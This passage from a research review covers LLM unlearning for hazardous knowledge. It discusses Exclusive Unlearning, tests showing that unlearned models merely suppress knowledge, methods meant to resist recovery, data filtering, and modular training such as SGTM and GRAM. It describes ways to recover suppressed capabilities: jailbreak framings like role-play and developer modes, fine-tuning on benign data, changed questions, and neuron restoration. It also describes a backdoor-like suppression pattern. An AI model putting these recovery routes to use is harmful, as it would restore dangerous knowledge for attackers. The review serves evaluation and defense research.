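| OLMo-2-7B | 71.3 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 42.0 | 0.0 |

On the two smallest models, the list gave nearly the same protection and mathematical ability. Eraser's results varied just as much between models, with no harmful replies on Llama-3.2-3B and 45.5% harmful replies on OLMo-2-1B. Exclusive Unlearning's advantage is that it worked on every model in both domains, which matters to a developer who can't test every attack.

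### How far the results depend on the settings

Sasaki and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of λ, which is truer of mathematics than of medicine. In mathematics, every value from 0.2 to 0.95 kept harmful replies at or below 1%. In medicine, OLMo-2-1B with λ = 0.8 gave harmful replies to 12.0% of the 217 plain questions, compared with 0.9% for the original model, and only λ = 0.95 solved the problem. They chose λ using the same questions they used for the final scores, so new questions might give slightly worse figures.

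The generated text matters more. They changed one setting at a time for Llama-3.2-1B with medical retention and measured the percentage of harmful replies.

| Setting | 217 plain questions | The same with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 30.9 | 21.6 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Temperature 5.0 | 22.6 | 7.6 |
| No limit on which tokens it may pick | 28.1 | 61.6 |
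| User messages of 16 tokens | 0.0 | 39.9 |
| User messages of 256 tokens | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Replies of 16 tokens | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4,000 conversations | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| 20,000 conversations | 1.4 | 0.0 |

At a temperature of 0.7, the model probably generates too narrow a range of conversations. At 2.0, much of the text is noise unless the tokens that can be sampled are limited. A model that learns to be uncertain after noise can still answer a clear request. Training on short user messages protected against plain questions but not against jailbreaks, perhaps because jailbreak prompts are long and the model was never trained to forget after a long message. A developer whose users paste in whole documents should therefore test prompts much longer than those in this experiment.

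When Sasaki and colleagues drew the forget data from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large mixed corpus, the model gave harmful replies more often than when they used the model's own text. They attribute this to the model's text reflecting its knowledge more directly. The difference in format may also have contributed, since the model's own text consisted of conversations, like the harmful requests in the tests.

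### Where the border of the domain runs

To see why jailbreaks fail, Sasaki and colleagues gave the unlearned Llama-3.2-1B 100 inputs of each of five kinds: medical instructions, harmful questions, the same harmful questions inside a jailbreak prompt, general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and school science questions from ARC-Easy. They plotted the last layer's activation just before the reply to each input in two dimensions.

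Harmful inputs lay far from the medical ones, with or without a jailbreak. In the model that had unlearned a list, the jailbreak moved harmful questions towards the general inputs, where the model still answered normally. That shift would not help a jailbreak against Exclusive Unlearning, which makes the model forget most of the general inputs too. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a two-dimensional plot with the same weakness as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

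The retained region includes some non-medical inputs. The model could still answer questions about falling asleep and about genes, which is understandable. But it could also write an apology to a customer whose order was late, answer a question about nuclear fusion, and play a character in a post-apocalyptic world. The last is worrying because many jailbreaks begin with role-play.

General ability fell substantially, though not always to the level of random guessing. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after unlearning that retained medical knowledge.

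| Test (score from guessing) | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science (25) | 58.6 → 41.1 | 70.5 → 57.4 | 69.2 → 53.2 | 76.3 → 47.9 |
| PIQA, everyday physical tasks (50) | 74.0 → 58.4 | 75.8 → 60.7 | 74.8 → 63.1 | 77.3 → 64.2 |
| MMLU, academic subjects (25) | 31.3 → 24.9 | 39.3 → 29.8 | 34.5 → 24.0 | 44.2 → 23.1 |
| GSM8K, maths problems (0) | 13.1 → 0.5 | 18.5 → 0.0 | 42.7 → 1.1 | 71.3 → 0.4 |

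OLMo-2-7B lost almost all its ability to solve maths problems. The method is meant to do this, but a medical assistant may have to work out a dose from a patient's weight. A list of what to keep can be incomplete, just as a forget set can, but an omission from the list of what to keep makes the model less useful rather than more dangerous. Tests should therefore cover the supporting skills the domain needs as well as the domain itself.

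Biology is close to medicine, so a medical model may keep much of the biology that WMDP treats as hazardous. Sasaki and colleagues measured harmful replies but did not run the WMDP questions, so their results do not show how much hazardous knowledge the model retains in fields close to medicine.

### Harmful requests inside the domain

A medical model must be able to answer questions about dangerous drug combinations and the effects of an overdose. Someone could also ask it how to sedate another person without their knowledge, and Exclusive Unlearning does not train the model to treat this differently from a question about anaesthesia. Sasaki and colleagues took their harmful questions from general collections and did not test harmful medical requests separately.

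Exclusive Unlearning might make a model comply with harmful medical requests more often than the original model did. It includes the same medical fine-tuning that, on its own, made the models more willing to answer harmful questions. Forgetting more than offsets the loss of refusals outside medicine, but the retention loss protects the model's ability to answer medical questions. A developer could add refusals of harmful medical requests to the retain set, which would again require listing harms, but only medical ones.

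An attacker who knows that the model is a medical assistant could also disguise an unrelated request as a medical case. Sasaki and colleagues took their 20 jailbreak prompts from earlier work and did not adapt them to a medical model. The prompts include role-plays, supposed developer modes, split-up questions and a computer-optimised string that was the same for every model. The near-zero success rates therefore apply to attackers who use published prompts, and may not hold against someone who tries many medical disguises.

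Further training is a more certain weakness. When Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on only 400 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate rose to about 40%. Alpaca contains ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe, so this training is unlikely to have taught the model much about causing harm. They conclude that the method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them from the weights. The phrase "forgetting everything else" therefore accurately describes only the model's outputs.

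### Comparisons with Safe Unlearning and topic filters

The April paper doesn't include Safe Unlearning among its baselines, even though it takes its harmful questions and jailbreak prompts from that work. 佐々木 and colleagues compared Safe Unlearning with Exclusive Unlearning on Llama-3.2-1B and report that Exclusive Unlearning gave stronger protection. The difference on larger models may be small. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues had used Safe Unlearning to reduce the success of hand-written jailbreaks on unseen questions to 0.8%, while leaving MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. If Safe Unlearning did as well under the same tests, a developer who chose Exclusive Unlearning would give up most of a model's general ability to lower jailbreak success by less than one percentage point.

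More importantly, Sasaki and colleagues did not compare their method with a topic filter, a small program that blocks everything off topic and leaves the model unchanged. Such a filter is the obvious solution if a product should answer only medical questions.

The nearest evidence is from *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), in which IBM researchers studied how to make a model accept some tasks and reject the rest. The researchers tested a system prompt (a written instruction to the model), fine-tuning on refusals, DPO, Circuit Breakers and a probe. The probe comes closest to a topic filter and doesn't change the model. It averages the model's activations for a request at each layer and feeds them to a small neural network, which accepts or rejects the request.

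In one experiment, Mistral-7B was supposed to accept only maths problems and descriptions of programs whose result it had to compute. Training included six kinds of task to reject, such as summaries and dialogue. The last column gives the results for kinds of request that were not in the training data.

| Method | Allowed requests refused | Other requests refused, seen kinds | Other requests refused, new kinds |
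|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

A filter that refuses 93% of new kinds of request without damaging the model is a serious competitor. But in a second experiment, where the model was supposed to accept six varied kinds of task, this probe wrongly refused 19% of the allowed requests. It also did badly on small models, which Sasaki and colleagues mostly used. Yunis and colleagues found it among the more robust methods against adversarial prompts, but no method was close to perfect. The requests it was meant to refuse were irrelevant rather than harmful, so these percentages can't be compared with the attack success rates for Exclusive Unlearning.

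Yunis and colleagues had to supply examples of what to reject, and fine-tuning on refusals worked much better when the examples were diverse. The conversations in Exclusive Unlearning could serve as these examples, since a model can generate them on almost any subject. A fair test would be to train a probe to separate these conversations from the medical data, then attack both the model filtered by that probe and the unlearned one. Nobody has published that comparison. Exclusive Unlearning might still do better against a disguised request, because a filter that reads only the request decides only once, while an unlearned model might become incoherent as soon as its answer moved away from medicine.

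### Building a narrow model in other ways

A developer who wants only medical ability might consider training a model on medical data alone. Sasaki and colleagues trained a randomly initialized model on only the medical or mathematical data. It produced strings such as "the the the" and scored almost zero. But 40,000 examples are far too few to teach a model a language, so the experiment doesn't rule out training a narrow model on a large medical corpus.

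Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a deeper obstacle using an artificial task. They trained small networks to determine whether the number of ones among 16 particular bits was odd or even. When the training data also included four easier versions with four bits each, 27 of 40 networks learned the task. When the data included only the 16-bit version, none did, even after two billion examples. Networks may therefore be able to learn some narrow skills only by also learning simpler ones. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that people do train specialised systems in many fields, including self-driving cars.

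They also tried pruning, which is another way to specify only what to keep. They measured how much each component of a network, such as a neuron, contributed to the wanted skill and deleted the components that contributed least. In their small networks, wanted and unwanted skills often shared neurons. After heavy pruning, a little more training on the wanted skill restored it, but some of the unwanted skill could often come back too. Pruning removed the unwanted skill robustly when they first trained the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that concentrated it in fewer neurons.

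Pruning removes parts of the network, whereas Exclusive Unlearning keeps them all and changes what they produce. A pruned model might therefore be harder to restore, but the evidence for robust removal comes from tiny networks on an artificial task. For language models, Michaud and colleagues tentatively conclude only that pruning makes better small specialised models than training from scratch or distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one.

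### Which deployments it suits

Exclusive Unlearning suits an assistant for a narrow domain that a company runs on its own servers, where users can't fine-tune the model or obtain its weights. The company must be able to describe the domain and have plenty of good examples from it, and users must accept that the model will refuse ordinary requests outside it. If the company plans to specialise the model further, it should do so before unlearning or repeat the unlearning afterwards, because training on even a few hundred ordinary examples can undo the protection.

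The method suits a mathematics tutor better than a medical assistant, because few harmful requests are mathematical and the mathematics results were less sensitive to λ. A medical product would need its own tests of harmful medical requests and of skills such as calculating doses. The method does not suit an assistant for a virology laboratory, because it would keep the most hazardous knowledge along with the rest of the domain. It also does not suit a general-purpose chatbot or a model whose weights the developer intends to publish.

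## Checking whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

An unlearned model that scores 25% on WMDP may have lost the facts, or it may only have lost the ability to pick the right letter. Training doesn't favour removing the facts, because NPO only requires the forget text to become less probable and RMU only requires scrambled activations at one layer. A small change that keeps the knowledge from reaching the output satisfies either loss, and the training algorithm probably finds such a change more easily than one that erases the knowledge.

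Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, which nobody could guess from general knowledge. Let Y stand for the correct year and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the year. If the organisation had begun a year later, and the training texts had reflected this, unlearning would have to produce weights that differ from the actual ones only by chance.

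Calculating this quantity for a real model would require training it many times with different facts, so researchers instead try to extract the facts. Their success rate sets a lower limit on how much information remains. If a question has two equally likely years as possible answers, the answer holds at most 1 bit of information. If researchers can extract the right answer from the weights for 90% of such questions, at least 0.53 bits per question remain on average. If they succeed only 50% of the time, the lower limit is zero, but this doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a better attempt might still extract it.

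### Training on some facts and testing on others

In the usual relearning test, researchers train an unlearned model on part of the forget set again and count the steps until its score recovers. A quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still there, but researchers rarely have a baseline for how quickly a model that had lost the knowledge would learn it again. The training may also teach the model the same answers that researchers then test it on. A method that only slows fine-tuning would also pass the test, even if the knowledge were still there.

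Deeb and Roger, working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, avoid much of this by training and testing on different facts. They make a model unlearn a set of facts, then randomly split the set into two groups, T and V. They then train the model on T and test it on V. In their experiments, T had 628 facts and V had 157.

This design only works if the facts are independent, meaning that those in T don't help the model work out those in V. If T contained the year a war began and V the year it ended, training on the first date would help the model guess the second, so a higher score would be weak evidence that the model still had the knowledge. If V contains the year of an unrelated event, the model can't learn the answer from T, so a correct reply has to come from what was already in the weights. Training on T may bring such facts back because unlearning gave the model a general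 tendency not to produce answers of this kind, and reversing that tendency for T also reverses it for V.

Three of their datasets cover knowledge from pretraining, the original training on a huge corpus. One consists of 20th-century events and their years, and another of MMLU subjects grouped so that the groups share little information. The third is a filtered version of WMDP, because several questions in the original rely on the same facts. Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and fine-tuning on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%, and calculated

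recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same training)

The original model needs the same extra training, because practice with multiple-choice questions can raise a score by itself. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 80%, a model that guessed at random among four options would still have a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, and subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the rate to about 83%. Each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. Neither guessing nor the margin of error changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still there.

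More forceful unlearning didn't remove the knowledge either. Deeb and Roger reduced RMU's retention weight until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Training on some of the historical years still restored a high score on the others, so the need to preserve utility doesn't seem to explain why these methods fail to remove knowledge. They also tested the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and it regained most of its lost accuracy.

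Deeb and Roger checked the test for false positives by inventing people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T. To check that the test would detect knowledge that was present, they taught a model such birth years to 98% accuracy while changing only the first half of its layers. They then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts remained in the first half. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birth years and 82% on the ones to be kept. Training on T raised the 35% to 83%. This was a hard case because the unlearning had to hide some people's birth years without hiding everyone's.

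When a model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning of all its layers, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods fell below 35%. That is close to what complete removal would give if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes that later training can easily reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but the result suggests that TOFU, ConceptGuard and other experiments in which researchers first teach a model the facts and then remove them may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

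A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts are gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might not reveal those in V. The test also suits facts better than skills, because it is hard to divide an ability such as programming into independent parts. But *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that many skills depend on information a developer could remove, such as the syntax of Python. If so, a developer could test for some dangerous skills by testing for the facts they require.

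### Changing the questions

Evaluators can also ask the model for the same facts in other forms, as in the ORT and UGBench tests, which takes less compute than checks that change the weights. If the model answers correctly, it still has the knowledge, provided that the new prompt doesn't give the answer away.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compares eight methods on three families of models. ELM did badly; adding one piece of irrelevant text to the prompt brought its accuracy back to 57.3%. RMU held up well, as did TAR, which trains a model against simulated attempts to restore the knowledge. But Deeb and Roger's test recovered most of what RMU had supposedly removed. They also note that RMU resisted many automated jailbreaks but failed against ones written by people. A developer who had tested RMU only by changing the prompts, or only with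 automated jailbreaks, would have concluded that it removes knowledge.

*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research with a similar outcome. Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten specific information, but changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. The study distinguishes between appearing to forget information and resisting its recovery. A method can do well on the first and badly on the second, so a developer needs a separate pass mark for each.

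Ordinary users can sometimes recover private information as well. *AI có thực sự biết quên hay chỉ giả vờ quên?*, a Vietnamese news report from Báo Mới, covers research by Lê Khắc Như Uyên, a doctoral student at RMIT University Vietnam. She found that role-play, gradual persuasion and manipulative prompts could make models reveal information they should have forgotten. She gives the example of a model that responds that it doesn't know somebody's address, but reveals part of it when playing an assistant updating that person's contact details. She proposes judging unlearning by resistance to deliberate extraction as well as by forgetting and utility, and says that no existing test can guarantee that a model has forgotten something.

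### Reading answer probabilities and neurons

Researchers with access to a model's activations can also train a probe to predict the right answer from them before the model writes anything. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the answer, but if it fails, the weights may still contain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that probes get low accuracy on RMU models that people can still jailbreak. RMU disrupts the activations, which stops the model from answering and also makes the probe less accurate.

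In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used answer probabilities and individual neurons to examine public models that other people had trained to forget the WMDP cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that models gave to the answers themselves, as well as to the letters A to D. For a harmless question such as which planet is nearest the Sun, a model might give the four letters almost equal probabilities, and so score at chance, but still give "Mercury" a higher probability than "Venus", "Earth" or "Mars". According to Infobae, a news site, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

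A model without any knowledge would rank the right answer first about 25% of the time if the wording gave no clues. However, right answers may sound more natural than wrong ones, and this may be true of many of the questions that the original model got right. A model without the knowledge would therefore probably rank the right answer first somewhat more than 25% of the time, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a figure above half in so many models.

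The other nine models had not necessarily lost the knowledge. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives results for two methods, K-FADE and CUT. Models trained with these methods ranked the right answer first only 32% to 47% of the time. Unlearning had shifted their internal signals in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. When the researchers cancelled this shift, the figure rose to 72% to 84%. Counting the models that pass the halfway mark would miss knowledge hidden in this way.

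The study found two main patterns of suppression:

| | Disruption triggered by the subject | Suppression near the output |
|---|---|---|
| What seems to happen | Cybersecurity text sets off noise that spoils the calculation of the answer | The model works out the answer in its middle layers, and later layers push it down |
| Where it occurs | Methods with the best results on the standard test | Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR |
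| Change in the neurons | Some respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text and stay weak on other text | Some that were already active on all text become 3 to 50 times stronger, or hundreds of times with TAR |
| Effect on other text | Little | Damage to cybersecurity text and other text alike |

Shone and Dunlap compare the first pattern to a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a trigger. This comparison fits the earlier explanation of how RMU covers a whole subject. One might expect the second pattern from losses that depend only on output probabilities, since training can lower those probabilities without changing the earlier stages of the calculation.

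Restoring neurons gave more direct evidence. One of the models has about 460,000 neurons. In several of the models, restoring only a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed correct answers rank first again, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. A few dozen neurons could hardly contain the missing knowledge, so the rest of the network must still have had it. The experiment requires neurons from the original model, and an attacker who had that model could simply use it, so the experiment is more a way to measure suppression than a realistic attack.

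These results fit poorly with a finding in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* that accuracy calculated from logits closely matched accuracy in the written answers. The paper takes this as a sign that models are unlikely to hide knowledge by changing the format of their answers. Both findings could be right if those logits belonged to the option letters. A model that can no longer connect "Mercury" with the letter B would fail on both the letter's logit and its written choice, but might still assign the highest probability to "Mercury" itself.

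WMDP may favor methods that hide knowledge over methods that erase it. Its forget documents don't contain the answers to most of the cybersecurity test questions, so a method that erased only the facts in those documents might barely lower the score. To do well, a method has to affect facts outside the documents, and a trigger that responds to anything about cybersecurity is an easy way to do this. According to Infobae, the researchers similarly think that a technique that really erased the information might not do well on current tests. They also doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge missing from the list of data to remove.

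The study covers only one subject and one set of multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't test Anthropic's commercial models. The 23 models belong to families of related methods, so 14 out of 23 is not an estimate of how often unlearning fails in general. The researchers also didn't test whether the models could help anyone carry out an attack, and ranking the right answer first doesn't show that they could. The results cover only existing methods, so they don't show that removal is impossible.

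### Methods designed to resist recovery

Several research groups have tried to make unlearning last. Some try to design the training loss so that the knowledge is harder to recover, some look for the neurons that hide it, and some transfer the model's remaining abilities to a new network.

Fan and colleagues took the first course in 2025, when they combined unlearning with sharpness-aware minimisation, an established training technique. Instead of requiring a low forgetting loss only at the final weights θ, it requires one at nearby weights too:

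L(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ) + λ × L_retain(θ)

Here δ is a small change to the weights and ρ limits its size. Near a minimum, moving one weight by δ raises the loss by roughly ½aδ², where a measures how sharply the loss curves. A move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if a is 100, but only by 0.005 if a is 1. Sharpness-aware training steers the model toward flatter minima, where a little further training changes less. But it only protects against changes of about size ρ, and someone who fine-tunes for longer can move the weights further. Even at a flat minimum, the knowledge may still be present but suppressed in a way that is hard to disturb.

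TAR and RepNoise are earlier methods with the same aim. RepNoise tries to replace a model's representations of harmful material with noise. Deeb and Roger applied their test to a RepNoise model released by its developers. When they searched the training settings more extensively, fine-tuning this model gave accuracy as good as fine-tuning the original. They also report that TAR is vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. A developer who tests a hardened model with only one kind of fine-tuning can therefore easily overestimate its resistance.

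*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) describes all existing unlearning techniques as easy to reverse, whether by fine-tuning, jailbreaks, a few examples in the prompt, disabling refusals or unusual inputs. These techniques include disrupting activations, simulating an attacker during training, and looking for harmful neurons and switching them off.

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, argue that methods such as RMU have no principled way to choose where in the model to intervene, and that methods based on output probabilities are vulnerable to fine-tuning on unrelated, safe data. Their method, ALMPU, addresses both problems. The second problem can arise by accident, because a customer who fine-tunes a model for an ordinary purpose may bring back what the developer had suppressed. Exclusive Unlearning, which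 also works on output probabilities, lost much of its protection after fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples.

*Erase or Hide?*, a 2026 ICLR paper, argues that widely used unlearning methods leave the target knowledge in place and strengthen other neurons that suppress it. It calls these spurious unlearning neurons and attributes relearning to them. They closely resemble the greatly strengthened neurons in the Anthropic study, although the paper is about private and sensitive information. Its method, Ssiuu, estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output and penalises the growth of this negative influence during unlearning, so training should have to weaken the knowledge itself. This is a more promising aim than slowing relearning, because it targets the mechanism that makes recovery easy.

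Distillation goes further by discarding the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, published in 2025, starts with an ordinary unlearned model and trains a new, randomly initialised network to copy its outputs. Knowledge that remains in the unlearned model but never affects those outputs should not reach the new network. Suppression can therefore be enough as a first step, provided it keeps the knowledge out of all the outputs used for copying.

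The experiments used harmless abilities. One task was to forget Korean while keeping English, and another was to forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The distilled models resisted relearning more than the models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases nearly as much as the gold standard used for comparison. But when RMU had suppressed arithmetic poorly, the distilled model also relearned it quickly, because some of the ability had passed to it through the unlearned model's outputs. Hazardous biology could be harder to remove than Korean, since it is much less clearly separated from the biology that a developer wants to keep.

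Distillation also takes far more computation than ordinary unlearning, because it trains a new network. A variant called UNDO lets developers choose how much robustness to give up in exchange for using less computation. One participant in the discussion of the work found UNDO's results surprisingly weak and doubted that many developers would want this compromise. Another, simpler proposal in the same discussion is to train a classifier on a small amount of labelled data and use it to decide which tokens the new network should not copy. This would make unlearning unnecessary, but success would depend on how well the classifier recognised the harmful material.

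### When suppression is enough

People who use a model through a company's interface normally can't see its activations, change its neurons or train it. They can only change what they ask, so changed questions and jailbreaks are the most relevant tests. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removal, because a model could in principle keep the knowledge and still resist every jailbreak. They still prefer removal as a goal, since nobody can try every jailbreak and researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist them.

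As long as the company controls the weights, it can make suppression more reliable by monitoring requests, limiting repeated attempts and correcting the model when somebody gets around the suppression. If it lets customers fine-tune the model through its interface, it gives them part of what they need to restore the knowledge, even if it never releases the weights. In that case, it should repeat its tests after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on harmless data.

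Suppression is a poor safeguard for models with public weights. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, argues in *Deep Ignorance* that suppression is plausibly effective only when people can use a model solely through interfaces that the developer monitors. Existing safety training for open models has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, while models trained from the start on filtered data have withstood far more. An attacker can also work on a downloaded copy for as long as necessary without anyone noticing. The developer can't withdraw downloaded copies when a new method of recovery appears, so a model that passes today's relearning tests could still become unsafe later.

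## Keeping hazardous knowledge out or separate during training

A developer who trains a model from scratch may be able to avoid unlearning by filtering hazardous texts out of the training data, or by using those texts to train only a part of the network that can be deleted later. Neither option is available to someone who starts from a finished model. Both also require the developer to decide what counts as hazardous before pretraining, the most expensive stage.

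### Filtering the training data

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, written with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tests filtering on hazardous biology. The filter has two stages:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, lists key terms from the 24,453 biology documents that accompany WMDP. A program searches every training document for these terms, keeps those with fewer than two, and passes the rest to the second stage.
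2. A small classifier estimates the probability that each remaining document contains hazardous biology. The program removes the document if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

The keyword search takes little computation, but it can flag harmless texts, such as a leaflet that advises people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens. The classifier is meant to keep such texts in the training data. The researchers trained it on 198,184 documents, including examples of hazardous and ordinary biology labelled by experts. Running it took about 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model.

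The experiment compared three models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens with more high-quality and specialised material. One model's data was unfiltered. The "strong filter" model's data went through only the keyword stage, which removed 8.42% of the documents from the first phase and 9.36% from the second. The "weak filter" model's data went through the same keyword stage in the first phase, but through both the keyword stage and the classifier in the second, which removed only 4.96%. The classifier therefore affected only the last eleventh of one model's training. The experiment shows that a blunt keyword filter works, but provides less evidence about how well a precise one would.

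On WMDP biology questions without answer options in the prompt, the filtered models scored at about chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which reroutes internal activations. The unfiltered model reached only about 50%, well below the models on which Li and colleagues tested RMU, so there was less knowledge to keep out. The researchers found no loss of general ability outside biology.

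When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models resisted this attack better than any of the alternatives. They estimate that filtering improved resistance more than tenfold over safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, as one would expect if the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

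The result has two weaknesses. First, the filter's keywords and the text for the attack both came from the WMDP documents, which include papers that the test questions are based on. A hazard missing from these documents could pass the filter without affecting the score. Second, as EleutherAI's team acknowledge, 10,000 steps is not many for an attacker who can already run 100. They think it would be harder to collect good training text, especially text more dangerous than the WMDP documents, but they did not test how much text an attacker would need.

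### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of WMDP papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for them with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract in the prompt. Filtering is therefore a weaker safeguard for a model that can search the web, if the missing information is easy to find there.

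Filtering also seems to work poorly for harmful expression. The researchers tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, whereas being abusive or complying with a dangerous request requires no precise knowledge. This explanation is speculative, but it fits Atil and colleagues' finding that a method for unlearning hazardous knowledge hardly reduced toxicity.

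### Confining hazardous text to removable weights

A filter has to put each document in or out, and it will make mistakes both ways. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead keep the hazardous text and control which weights learn from it. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the hazardous subject, and treats training text in three ways:

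| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rest of the network learns from the harmless examples to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets these weights to zero.

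The method is meant to tolerate missing labels. Once the reserved weights have specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject should mostly change those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights, whereas a filter that missed the same text would leak all of it. Larger models leaked less, though the largest was tiny by current standards.

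Spanish is much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from medicine. In a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared SGTM with a narrow filter that removed biology articles and a wide one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses the damage as lost computation. A value of 38% means an ordinary model could have reached the same prediction loss with 38% less training.

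| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Wide filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on other articles. Shilov and colleagues point out that, at any given loss on the subjects to be kept, SGTM had removed more biology than either filter. But a developer gets only the final model, and by the end of training the narrow filter had removed nearly as much biology as SGTM, with far less damage to medicine and chemistry. SGTM is worth using only if removing the last few percent of biology matters. It may matter for a large model, which could learn something dangerous from a few missed documents, but these experiments are too small to show it.

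The evidence on relearning is stronger. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. This took 13 million biology tokens after unlearning with RMU, 85 million with the narrow filter, and 92 million with either the wide filter or SGTM. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so restoring the SGTM model took about two-thirds of the original amount, while restoring the RMU model took about a tenth.

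In principle, the developer could also keep the complete model, including the reserved weights, for trusted users. But that model was poor at biology, with a compute loss of 85%, because labelled biology text could train only the small reserved part. Letting biology text also update some shared weights greatly improved the complete model, and deleting the reserved weights still caused strong forgetting.

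### GRAM: a module for each category

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extend the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on or off separately. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company that collaborated with Anthropic on the project. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small extra MLP to each layer for every hazardous category. If h is the layer's input, C the main MLP and Eᵢ the module for category i, the output is

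C(h) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Training and use go as follows:

1. For a batch of virology text, switch on the virology module and always update it. Update the general weights only some of the time.
2. For a batch of general text, update the general weights. Some of the time, also switch on and update a random module, so that the model learns to handle general text whether or not a module is on.
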